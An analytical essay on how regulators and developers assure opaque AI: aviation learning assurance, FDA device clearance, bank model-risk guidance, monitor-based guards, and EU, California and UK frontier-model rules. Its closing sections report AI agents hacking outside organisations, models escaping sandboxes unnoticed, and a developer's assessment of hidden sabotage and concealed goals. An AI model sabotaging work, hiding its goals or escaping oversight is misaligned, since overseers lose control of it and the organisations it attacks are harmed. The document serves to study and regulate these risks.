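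Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting sepsis that doctors had already begun to treat. Narayanan and Kapoor blame such mistakes on complex models with too many inputs. But a doctor who saw a list of the inputs might have spotted this mistake, so secrecy may have mattered as much as complexity.

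Opaque models offer much greater benefits for images, speech, video and language. A photograph can contain millions of numbers, none of which means anything alone. Leslie writes that ordinary methods of interpretation stop working at that scale.

If a readable screening tool did exist, it might be worth some loss of accuracy. Suppose it saved 40 lives a year instead of 50, but doctors could inspect it for faults, and this reduced the highest plausible chance of a disaster from 5% to 1%. Its worst expected result would be:

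40 − 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 lives saved a year

The hospitals would give up at most 10 lives a year for a tool that does more good than harm across its whole range. But they would need evidence that the doctors could find the faults, because a fault is easy to miss in a readable model as large as the one Caruana and colleagues built to predict hospital readmissions.

### Should refusal be the default?

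Wood and Rebera argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (July 2026) that, other things being equal, people should choose direct human action or a "deterministic system" over an opaque one, unless the opaque one clearly improves results, simplifies the work or needs fewer resources. The contrast with deterministic systems is misleading, because a neural network with fixed weights can give the same output every time and still be impossible to understand. Their main idea, though, is that opacity makes a system harder to predict and control, so the person who wants to use it should have to justify it.

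Wood and Rebera write mainly about armed forces, and their main example also shows how refusing to use an opaque system can do harm. A commander is following an enemy's movements and can cope for now, but if the enemy opens a second front, she will have more decisions than she can make well. Her other officers are equally busy, and her simpler machines can't take over enough of the work. If she refuses to use an opaque system, she will become tired, small errors will accumulate, and people may die. Wood and Rebera call judgement a limited resource, and conclude that she should consider handing over some tasks to save it for others. For example, she might let the system shoot down incoming missiles and continue to choose all other targets herself.

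Wood and Rebera's conditions are that the commander should first look for a simpler system or a person who can help, and should not deploy the machine unless she has some idea of what mistakes it could make. The less she knows, the more tightly she should limit where, when and how long it operates. One weakness of the argument is that it relies on the commander to recognise that her judgement is failing, and exhausted people are often bad at this. Wood and Rebera partly answer this by saying that superiors should withhold such systems from people who cannot judge their own limits.

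Hospitals short of radiologists are in a similar position, since tired doctors also miss tumours. London argues that preferring simpler models can be lethal, and his argument applies equally to preferring no model. Refusing the tool by default could lead to 50 deaths a year for as long as the evidence remained unclear, and the hospitals might feel less responsible for those deaths than for deaths the tool caused.

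A default matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because it determines who has to produce more evidence. Developers can usually test their systems more easily than patients can, so there is good reason to put the burden on developers. This is a weaker reason to refuse a closely monitored trial, which may be the only way to get the evidence. Refusal is easier to justify when the harm would be irreversible, or when a system whose reasoning people can follow would perform nearly as well.

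### Patients who become test subjects

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that using a technology in society before anyone has much experience with it is a kind of experiment. He thinks people should judge it as one instead of pretending to know its risks and benefits in advance, and he adapts principles from medical ethics into 16 conditions for doing so. Several of these conditions concern harm. There should be no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, and those in charge should contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, monitor the results, expand gradually, and be able and willing to stop.

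The screening trial could meet these conditions. The hospitals would start with 5% of patients, re-read a sample of scans, and return to ordinary screening if something went wrong. A chatbot developer could meet some of them by offering the model to a few users through its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer stop the experiment.

Other conditions concern consent and fairness. Van de Poel argues that a democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and that the people taking part should know about it, have some influence over it and be able to leave. He also wants those in charge to distribute the risks and benefits fairly, protect vulnerable people, and reverse any harm or compensate for it. A hospital can ask a patient whether she wants the network to read her scan, and have a doctor read it if she refuses. But nobody can ask every pedestrian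 to consent to a driverless car, or every possible victim of fraud to consent to a language model. Approval by a public body has to replace their personal consent, and it is a poor substitute if the body knows only what the developer has chosen to tell it.

HSE's limits already take some account of who bears a risk. The limit for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society", is ten times stricter than the one for workers. HSE also warns that a low average risk may fall unfairly on especially vulnerable people.

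The average for the screening tool conceals a problem of this kind. Spread over 2 million patients, the hidden fault added at most 1 in 20,000 to each person's yearly risk of death. But suppose that all 2,000 deaths would occur among 20,000 patients with an unusual kind of tumour. At the top of the engineers' range, the added risk for each of them is:

5% × 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.5%, or 1 in 200 a year

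This is 50 times HSE's limit for the public. Most of the people the tool saves would have other kinds of tumour, so one group of patients would bear the risk and another would get most of the benefit. The hospitals could not warn the first group, because nobody would know who was in it until the fault appeared.

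## What do regulators of aircraft, medical devices and banks ask for instead of an explanation?

Before the hospitals could buy the screening tool in the United States, its maker would need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Aircraft makers and banks also answer to regulators, who were checking software and statistical models long before neural networks became common. None of these regulators demands a full account of how a network reaches its outputs. For narrow tasks they accept other evidence, and they limit what the network may do.

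### Why aircraft software has a paper trail

For ordinary aircraft software, American and European authorities accept a standard called DO-178C. Engineers write down what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and write code to meet each one. Suppose the software must warn the pilots if the plane is below 500 feet with its wheels up. An inspector can trace this requirement to the lines of code that compare the height with 500, and to the tests of those lines. The inspector can also trace any line of code back to the requirement it helps meet.

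The engineers record which lines of code run during the tests. If they have tested every requirement and some lines have never run, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody asked for. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Here they would test the plane at 400 feet with its wheels up, at 400 feet with wheels down, and at 600 feet with wheels up.

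This trail cannot be followed in a neural network. In Pai's example of a network that warns pilots about No Entry signs, the requirement to recognise a sign cannot be traced to any particular weight. Recording which lines of the program run doesn't help either, because every photograph is processed through every layer, which runs nearly the whole program whether or not the network recognises the sign. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wrote that the behaviour of systems that learn from data may be hard to describe fully by breaking down requirements in the usual way.

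### Learning assurance

EASA proposes a substitute called learning assurance, which traces a system's development through its data and training. Developers first define an operational design domain, which for the sign detector would include the light, the weather and the distance at which it must work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) explains that this definition also guides how developers choose and prepare the data. If the domain includes rain at dusk, they need pictures of signs in those conditions.

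Engineers usually draw ordinary software development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops AI for aircraft, describes a W instead. The developers set requirements for the data, train the network and check the result, which brings them to the middle peak of the W. Then they convert the network into the form that will run on the aircraft and test it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. They also do an independent check of the data and the learning process.

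Covering the domain can take a lot of data. Suppose the developers divide light, rain, distance, viewing angle and wear on the sign into four levels each:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 combinations

Developers need about 300 independent pictures without a miss to show, by the rule of three, that the network misses fewer than 1 sign in 100 in one combination of conditions. They would need about 307,000 to cover all the combinations. Few developers could photograph 300 different signs in heavy rain at dusk from a sharp angle, so most would have to argue that results from some combinations also apply to others. That argument depends on how the network generalises, which nobody can read from its weights.

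The domain also contains only the conditions that somebody listed. This one includes wear on the sign because an engineer thought of it, but it would leave out a condition that nobody thought of, as happened with the snow in the photographs of wolves. Some engineers object that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and cannot verify others at all. Learning assurance is still better than a test score alone, because an inspector can see which conditions the developers considered and ask about the ones they left out.

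### What a network may decide in an aircraft

Regulators also limit a network's authority. EASA distinguishes between systems that assist a person (Level 1), act under human oversight (Level 2), and operate with little or no human intervention (Level 3). It warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities check whether that person could realistically do what is expected of them when something goes wrong.

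EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal will apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). The rules were not yet in force in September 2026. The comment period had closed in March, but EASA still had to respond to the comments and publish the second proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In June, EASA also published draft guidance on Level 3 systems and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

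The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out its plans in *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training ends before it is used, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing during use. The FAA intends to start with lower-risk uses and build on that experience. The roadmap describes the direction of the agency's work but does not itself set certification requirements.

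For *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) interviewed ten experts on aviation safety or AI. They reported that Europe and the United States restricted AI to systems that were not safety-critical and did not allow it to learn in flight. An airline could collect data during flights, but if the developer used that data to change the software, it had to be certified again. This rule keeps the software in flight the same as the version that was tested, which is necessary for the rule of three to apply.

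One of the experts compared a network to a light bulb, which engineers can use safely if they know the average time between failures. This comparison makes networks look safer than they are, because bulbs burn out more or less at random and two rarely fail together, while a network that cannot recognise a faded sign will miss it in every aircraft that passes the sign. Other interviewees worried that flight records contain very few emergencies, when pilots most need good advice.

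### How the FDA clears a device

The FDA sets its requirements for a medical device according to the device's risk. Makers of the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route. The great majority of AI devices instead get 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. To get clearance for a new tumour detector, its maker might test it on stored scans with known diagnoses and compare its results with an older detector's.

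This route needs no explanation of how either detector works, and often no clinical trial. Its result depends heavily on the older device. If each new detector could find one percentage point fewer tumours than the one before and still count as equivalent, ten clearances could take the detection rate from 95% to 85%.

IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, went through more demanding tests. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten clinics. The system detected 87% of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the others. In 2018 the FDA authorised it through the De Novo route for adults with diabetes who had no previous diagnosis of the eye disease, using a particular camera. Its output is either a referral to an eye specialist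 or advice to come back for another test in a year. A narrow label and a trial on new patients take the place of an explanation here, much as they do for lithium.

Few AI devices have had a trial like this. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices cleared or approved from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, the makers reported only retrospective studies, which use data collected before the study began. None of the 54 devices the paper classed as high-risk had a prospective study, in which researchers enrol patients first and then follow what happens. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found prospective validation for 148 of 521 devices, including 22 with randomised trials, but no published clinical validation for 226. The two studies cover different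 years and classify evidence differently, so the higher share of prospective validation in the second does not measure how much practice has improved.

A retrospective test can be enough for a program that only moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list. But it can't show whether doctors will follow a tool's advice, or whether patients will do better as a result. London's defence of unexplained treatments relied on trials that measure patients' outcomes. The FDA has accepted most of these devices without an explanation or a trial of that kind.

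### Approving a change before anyone makes it

The maker of a neural network may want to retrain it every few months. Repeating the whole FDA application each time would be slow and discourage makers from correcting faults. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the maker's plan lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of a retinal tool wants it to work with a second camera. The plan would say which photographs the maker will use for retraining, which separate ones it will use for testing, and what scores the new version must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release the update without a new application, provided it follows the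 plan. The maker could not use the same plan to make the tool detect a different disease.

The FDA is then approving a procedure for judging networks that do not exist yet. That works without an explanation, but only if the tests are strict about repeated attempts. Suppose a retrained version that is really too inaccurate still has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tests 20 such versions on fresh samples and releases any that passes, the chance that a bad version gets through is:

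1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A plan can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or requiring a higher score after each failure. Otherwise the maker will probably eventually release a bad version without breaking any rule.

### What replaced the banking guidance of 2011

Banks use models to predict who will repay a loan, and a faulty model can lose money for years before anyone notices. American supervisors published guidance on such "model risk" in 2011. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance, but bankers and academics still cite it as if it applied. The new text is in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

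The new guidance keeps "effective challenge", in which experts independent enough to be objective criticise a model and have the standing to get it changed. They examine whether its design is sound, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use. For a traditional model, judging the design can mean checking the economic theory behind it. According to the guidance, interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical for some models. A validator could compare a neural network with a readable regression and investigate the loans on which they disagree. The comparison would miss any mistake that both models had learned from the same records.

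Comparing predictions with results is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, and 260 default instead of the expected 200. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is:

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

The result is more than four standard deviations too high, which would suggest the model is wrong if borrowers defaulted independently. But in a recession, many borrowers lose their jobs at the same time. A correlation between defaults of only 0.001 raises the standard deviation to about 46, so 260 defaults could easily occur in an ordinary bad year. The bank also never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so its loan records will not show whether the model wrongly rejects a whole group of reliable borrowers.

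Limits on use therefore matter as much as validation. The guidance warns that even an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it, and that extending a model to a new purpose may call for more analysis. A bank that urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete should consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Banks should also assess their models together, since several may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at once.

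The guidance is voluntary. The agencies say supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or AI agents, because both are new and changing quickly. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the 2011 guidance, said the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including these newer kinds.

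The OCC partly filled the gap in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which follows a recent executive order in calling AI "super intelligence". OCC (2026) tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Controls can become stricter as the possible consequences grow. By this reasoning, a simple rule-based program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. It suggests that a bank might have a person approve each action in advance, or monitor the system with a practical ability to intervene.

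State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, Pape (2026) reported in September that the agencies' umbrella group had published its own questions, lists of documents and risk tiers for examiners.

Banks do have to explain some decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant who is refused credit has a right to know the specific reasons. The OCC's framework leaves such duties unchanged and says that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. A bank might use a tool such as SHAP to identify the reasons, but another tool could rank the applicant's income and debts differently. A validator can approve a model because of its record, but the applicant needs a true account of one decision. The same network may therefore be acceptable for detecting fraud but a poor choice for refusing loans.

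### A guard around the network

Engineers can also limit how much they need to trust the network. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the principle that engineers should understand the critical parts of a system almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend surrounding the network with simpler systems that guard against its mistakes. Engineers can verify some of these guards by conventional methods. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this approach with trying to make the network itself trustworthy, and see a range of possible designs between the two.

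Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, show how to add a network to a plant that already has a working controller. A simple monitor watches the plant and decides, many times an hour or many times a second, whether the network or the old controller is in charge. If the plant has no separate safety system, the engineers must show three things:

- The monitor notices trouble and hands over control before the plant becomes unsafe.
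- The old controller can then keep the plant safe.
- Neither the network nor the monitor can stop the old controller from doing so.

Suppose the network controls the heating of a chemical tank that becomes dangerous at 120 °C. The worst it can do is turn the heater fully on, which warms the tank by 2 °C a minute. The monitor reads the thermometer every 30 seconds, so the tank can warm by 1 °C between readings. The thermometer may read 1 °C too low. After the old controller takes over, it needs three minutes to stop the temperature rising, which allows another 6 °C. The monitor must therefore switch at:

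120 − 1 − 1 − 6 = 112 °C

The numbers in this calculation describe only the heater, the thermometer and the cooling, not the network, so the calculation remains correct if the developer retrains the network every night. Winther and Fredriksen point out that such a design could even let a network keep learning while it runs, which is not allowed in aviation.

The network's mistakes still matter, but a rough estimate of them is enough. Suppose it lets the tank reach 112 °C ten times a year, and the thermometer, monitor and old controller together fail on 1 in 100,000 of these occasions. The yearly chance of an accident is:

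10 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10,000

The plant's owner can check the figure of ten a year within a few years. Showing by testing alone that an unguarded network causes an accident less than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 years without an accident. Engineers can use a fault tree to estimate the failure rate of the other parts, because those parts are simple and engineers have records of similar ones.

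The last of the three claims is the easiest to overlook. A network might save energy by opening and closing the cooling valve thousands of times a day. The thermometer would show nothing unusual, but the valve could wear out and then jam when the old controller had to use it. The engineers could fit a separate valve that the network cannot control.

The guard also limits how useful the network can be. If the tank works best at 115 °C, the network can't use that temperature, even if it would have managed it well. If the tank reaches 112 °C every hour, the old controller will run it most of the time and the owner will gain little from the network. Winther and Fredriksen regard this as a problem of reliability rather than safety, and reliability usually requires much weaker proof.

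EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, says that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

### When no simple check exists

The tank is an easy case because a thermometer measures the danger directly. Winther and Fredriksen also suggest simple safety functions for cars: radar and fixed rules to avoid collisions, and a cable under the road to keep the car in its lane. The cable helps only on roads that have one. Radar can detect a truck ahead, but it can't detect that police are closing the road. One of Waymo's driverless cars tried to get around police who were doing that.

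Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that a guard for a self-driving car usually needs machine learning to perceive other vehicles and people. They suggest ways to place less trust in such a guard, including several layers of defence, guards that work differently from one another, and very narrow operating domains. These measures help, but engineers can no longer calculate the guard's failure rate from simple parts, and different networks often make the same mistakes.

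Checking a network's answer on a cancer scan means reading the scan again. A second network may miss the same tumour. A doctor can reread the scan, but then the hospital saves little of her time. If she only glances at scans the network has cleared, she is no longer an independent check.

A safe fallback may not exist either. Operators can usually shut down a plant, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a hospital that switches off its screening tool still has patients waiting for results.

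Some tasks allow a partial check. A developer could add code that compares every dose a chatbot recommends with a table of maximum doses by age and weight. An inspector could verify the table and the few lines of code that use it, and the check would stop a tenfold overdose. It would not stop the chatbot from recommending a safe dose of antacid to someone who is having a heart attack. To catch that error, the check would have to interpret the patient's description of the pain, which would require much the same abilities as the chatbot has.

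## What must developers of general-purpose models show before release?

Product-safety rules are usually written for products with a stated use. The developer of a language model could truthfully state only "answering questions and carrying out tasks", which gives an inspector nothing definite to test. The developer can prepare for some uses, for example by adding a table of maximum doses to a chatbot because it knows that some people will ask about medicines, but it cannot foresee most of the other things they will ask.

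Lawmakers can respond by regulating each use where it happens. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer from April, a British technology minister (Narayan, 2026) favoured this approach for the vast majority of AI systems. A health regulator would check a hospital's chatbot, and a financial regulator a bank's. But nobody would check whether the same model can help a criminal break into an electricity company, because no regulator oversees how criminals use it. The European Union and California have therefore also placed duties on the developers of the most capable models, regardless of how people later use them.

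### Duties in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Developers must do more if their model has "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and has a significant effect on the European market, because of the model's reach or the harm it could do to health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is easy to check without listing the model's uses, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

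The EU AI Act's Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, contains most of the detail. Developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the Act. They write a framework for keeping systemic risks "acceptable" and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model explaining why they consider its release justified. They must normally use the best available methods, but may use a simpler one if it can conclusively rule out the risk. Unlike a nuclear operator, which has to meet a limit set by the government, each company proposes its own criterion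 for acceptable risk and provides the evidence that its model meets it. The AI Office judges whether the criterion and the evidence are good enough.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

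The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the office considered insufficient.

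The EU AI Office may struggle to judge what developers submit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found its planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 expanded the office's job by making it the sole supervisor of products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It is therefore responsible for ChatGPT as well as the GPT models.

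The same amendment delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, until December 2027 and its rules for AI inside regulated products until August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The EU is enforcing its rules for the most capable models, but not yet those for many of the uses that could hurt people.

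### California asks companies to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those where a model helps with biological weapons or evades its developer's control.

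A large developer does not need the state's permission to release a new model, but by the time it does so, it must publish a summary of its assessment of these risks, the results, and how much outsiders were involved. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger, it must alert an authority within 24 hours.

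*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check. The law is also meant to produce information for later laws, since nobody yet knows which precautions work. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

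The weakness of California's law is that a company can comply by publishing a vague framework and following it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the highest penalty is $1 million per violation. In the EU, a company with $20 billion in revenue could face a fine of $600 million. Ziosi and her co-authors call the law a first step and say California still needs stronger outside assessment and better incident reports.

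### Britain has experts but no statute

UK AISI tests models before release only when developers agree. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator. It has no guaranteed access to new models, and nobody has to act if its assessment of a model differs from the developer's.

The committee lists ten gaps in British policy. Among them, there is no evidence of safety before release, no defined limit on acceptable risk, no independent check on companies' claims, and no power to stop a release. These gaps depend on one another. If a developer had to submit evidence but no one had defined an acceptable risk, officials would have nothing to compare the evidence with. A finding that the risk was too high might change nothing if officials could not stop the release.

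The report is not law, but the government has been moving towards legislation. In a letter to the committee in September, Narayan said the government was still considering the full range of interventions. In October, the Chinese outlet TMTPost reported in *英国政府拟强制前沿人工智能企业报告安全风险并接受监测* that ministers were planning to require developers of the most advanced models to submit safety reports and accept monitoring.

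### Must the developer understand the model?

Neither the EU nor California requires a developer to know why its model gives a particular answer. The EU comes closest in an annex on technical documentation, under which developers must state what the model is designed to optimise and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". The words "as applicable" let developers provide much less than a literal reading would require, which is an explanation of billions of weights that no developer could give.

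GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that signatories of the EU code must also describe how they intend a model to behave. Testers can then check the model against that description. If a developer writes that its model should flag uncertain answers, for example, testers can count how often it fails to. But a developer can write the description without knowing whether training produced the intended behavior.

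The AI Office's recent questions also concern what developers do more than whether they can explain their models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), its requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A developer may release a model it cannot explain, although being able to explain it would give the developer better evidence to offer.

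### A safety case, step by step

A developer can organise its evidence into a safety case like the one for the mower, with a claim and an argument linking the evidence to it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers build such cases for AI. Its examples include a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model is not good enough at hacking to be dangerous.

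The top claim might be that releasing a certain chatbot with certain tools does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The developer divides this claim into risk models, which are accounts of who might attack whom and how. In one, an amateur uses the chatbot to break into a small company. In another, a skilled group uses it to find unknown flaws in a power station's software. For each risk model, the developer makes a smaller claim that the chatbot would not help that attacker enough to matter. The developer justifies this division by arguing that the risk models cover every serious route to an attack, and might support that argument by consulting security experts.

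Testers cannot let the model attack a real power station, so they choose proxy tasks that require similar skills, such as finding a planted flaw in a copy of the software. They also decide which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. If the model fails every task, the developer cites the results as evidence that it would fail at the real attack too.

Each of these arguments can be wrong even when the results are accurate. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of finding the flaw on each independent attempt, and testers give it ten attempts while an attacker makes a hundred. The chance of at least one success is:

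in the test: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

in the attack: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The testers would probably see no successes and conclude that the model lacked an ability that the attacker would probably find. If the developer writes out the argument, a reviewer can see how many attempts the testers made and object that there were too few. A published score alone would not show the problem.

A developer can argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities without interpreting its weights, but only while the model actually lacks them. Models have now found and exploited previously unknown flaws in software, so developers of the strongest models must instead argue that their safeguards will prevent misuse. Lee and colleagues cite such an argument by Clymer and colleagues, which combines descriptions of likely attackers, attempts to break the safeguards, and plans for responding if someone breaks them.

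### Why the older form breaks down

In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start a safety case from a specification, divide the system into parts, and show that they have dealt with the hazards of each. The case then stays largely the same until the design changes. Lee and colleagues give several reasons why this does not work for a language model. Developers discover many of its abilities only after training, so they cannot list every safety claim in advance. Its behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools and the documents it can search, so a case for the model alone does not cover the products that companies build with it.

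Often there is no correct answer to test against. Lee and colleagues apply their method to a government system that evaluates tenders. Two experienced officials might disagree about the best bid, so an assessor may only be able to claim that the system is no worse than the officials, whose reliability nobody has certified.

Lee and colleagues accept that safety engineers have always dealt with uncertainty, but they think that with AI more of it remains after the design is finished. They therefore want developers to make conditional claims that state the model version, the tools and the limits on use, and to reassess those claims as new results arrive. A claim might hold for one version of a chatbot as long as weekly checks find fewer than 1 dangerous answer in 100,000. This is sensible, but it tempts developers to relax the claim whenever the model fails to meet it, so someone outside the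 development team should control the acceptance criterion.

Some safety specialists think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without enough of the method's discipline. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), find significant limitations in the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have sketched. The hacking template departs from traditional practice by starting with a finished model and arguing that it is not dangerous, whereas aircraft engineers start looking for hazards while they can still change the design.

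A safety case can also go badly wrong in a traditional industry. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved and misjudged the one that probably caused the fire. Nancy Leveson, who developed the method of analysing unsafe commands, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice only the evidence that supports them. She recommends that they try to show it is unsafe. An AI developer has a strong commercial reason to conclude that its model is safe, so her advice applies at least as well to language models.

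### How one developer judged its own model

Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, from October 2025, shows how a developer can judge risk without failure rates. It assesses whether Claude Opus 4, which was in wide use inside Anthropic and elsewhere, might secretly tamper with an organisation's work and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had released the model five months earlier, so the report was a trial of the method and not the basis for the release.

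Tests of the model's behaviour made Anthropic moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic was also moderately confident that the model could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. It did not think these general arguments were enough on their own, so it also examined particular routes to harm, such as corrupting safety research or planting flaws in code. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". An internal review team and outside reviewers from METR agreed with that risk level but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

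The two general arguments work like a pair of backup pumps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that the model has dangerous goals and a 5% chance that it can hide sabotage. If these are independent, the chance of both is:

0.05 × 0.05 = 1 in 400

But a model that is good at hiding sabotage may also be good at hiding its goals from testers, so both failures could occur together. If half the models that might pass with hidden goals could also hide sabotage, the chance of both failures would be 1 in 40 (0.05 × 0.5). Readers of the report need to know how much its conclusion depends on treating the arguments as independent.

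Anthropic's "very low" rating is also not a number, so nobody can compare it with a fixed limit. The rating accurately reflects how little Anthropic could measure, but it leaves the company to decide both how large the risk is and whether it is acceptable. The argument that a model is incapable of serious harm also weakens with each generation, since UK AISI has found that newer models are better at escaping weak sandboxes unnoticed. A developer reaching the same verdict today would need stronger evidence about its model's goals or its monitoring.

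### Before anyone outside can use it

A model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and companies also use new models to write code and do research before releasing them. Rules that apply only at release come too late for these risks.

It is unclear how far the EU AI Act applies before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers think this puts the recent incidents outside the AI Office's authority. But the Act also requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's "development". The research exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test stops being research when an agent attacks a real company. The developer could reply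 that it never meant to test the agent in real-world conditions.

The EU may find everyday internal use of a model easier to regulate than testing. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as being on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal work does not apply to models with systemic risk. California addresses internal use more explicitly, requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk it poses, normally every three months.

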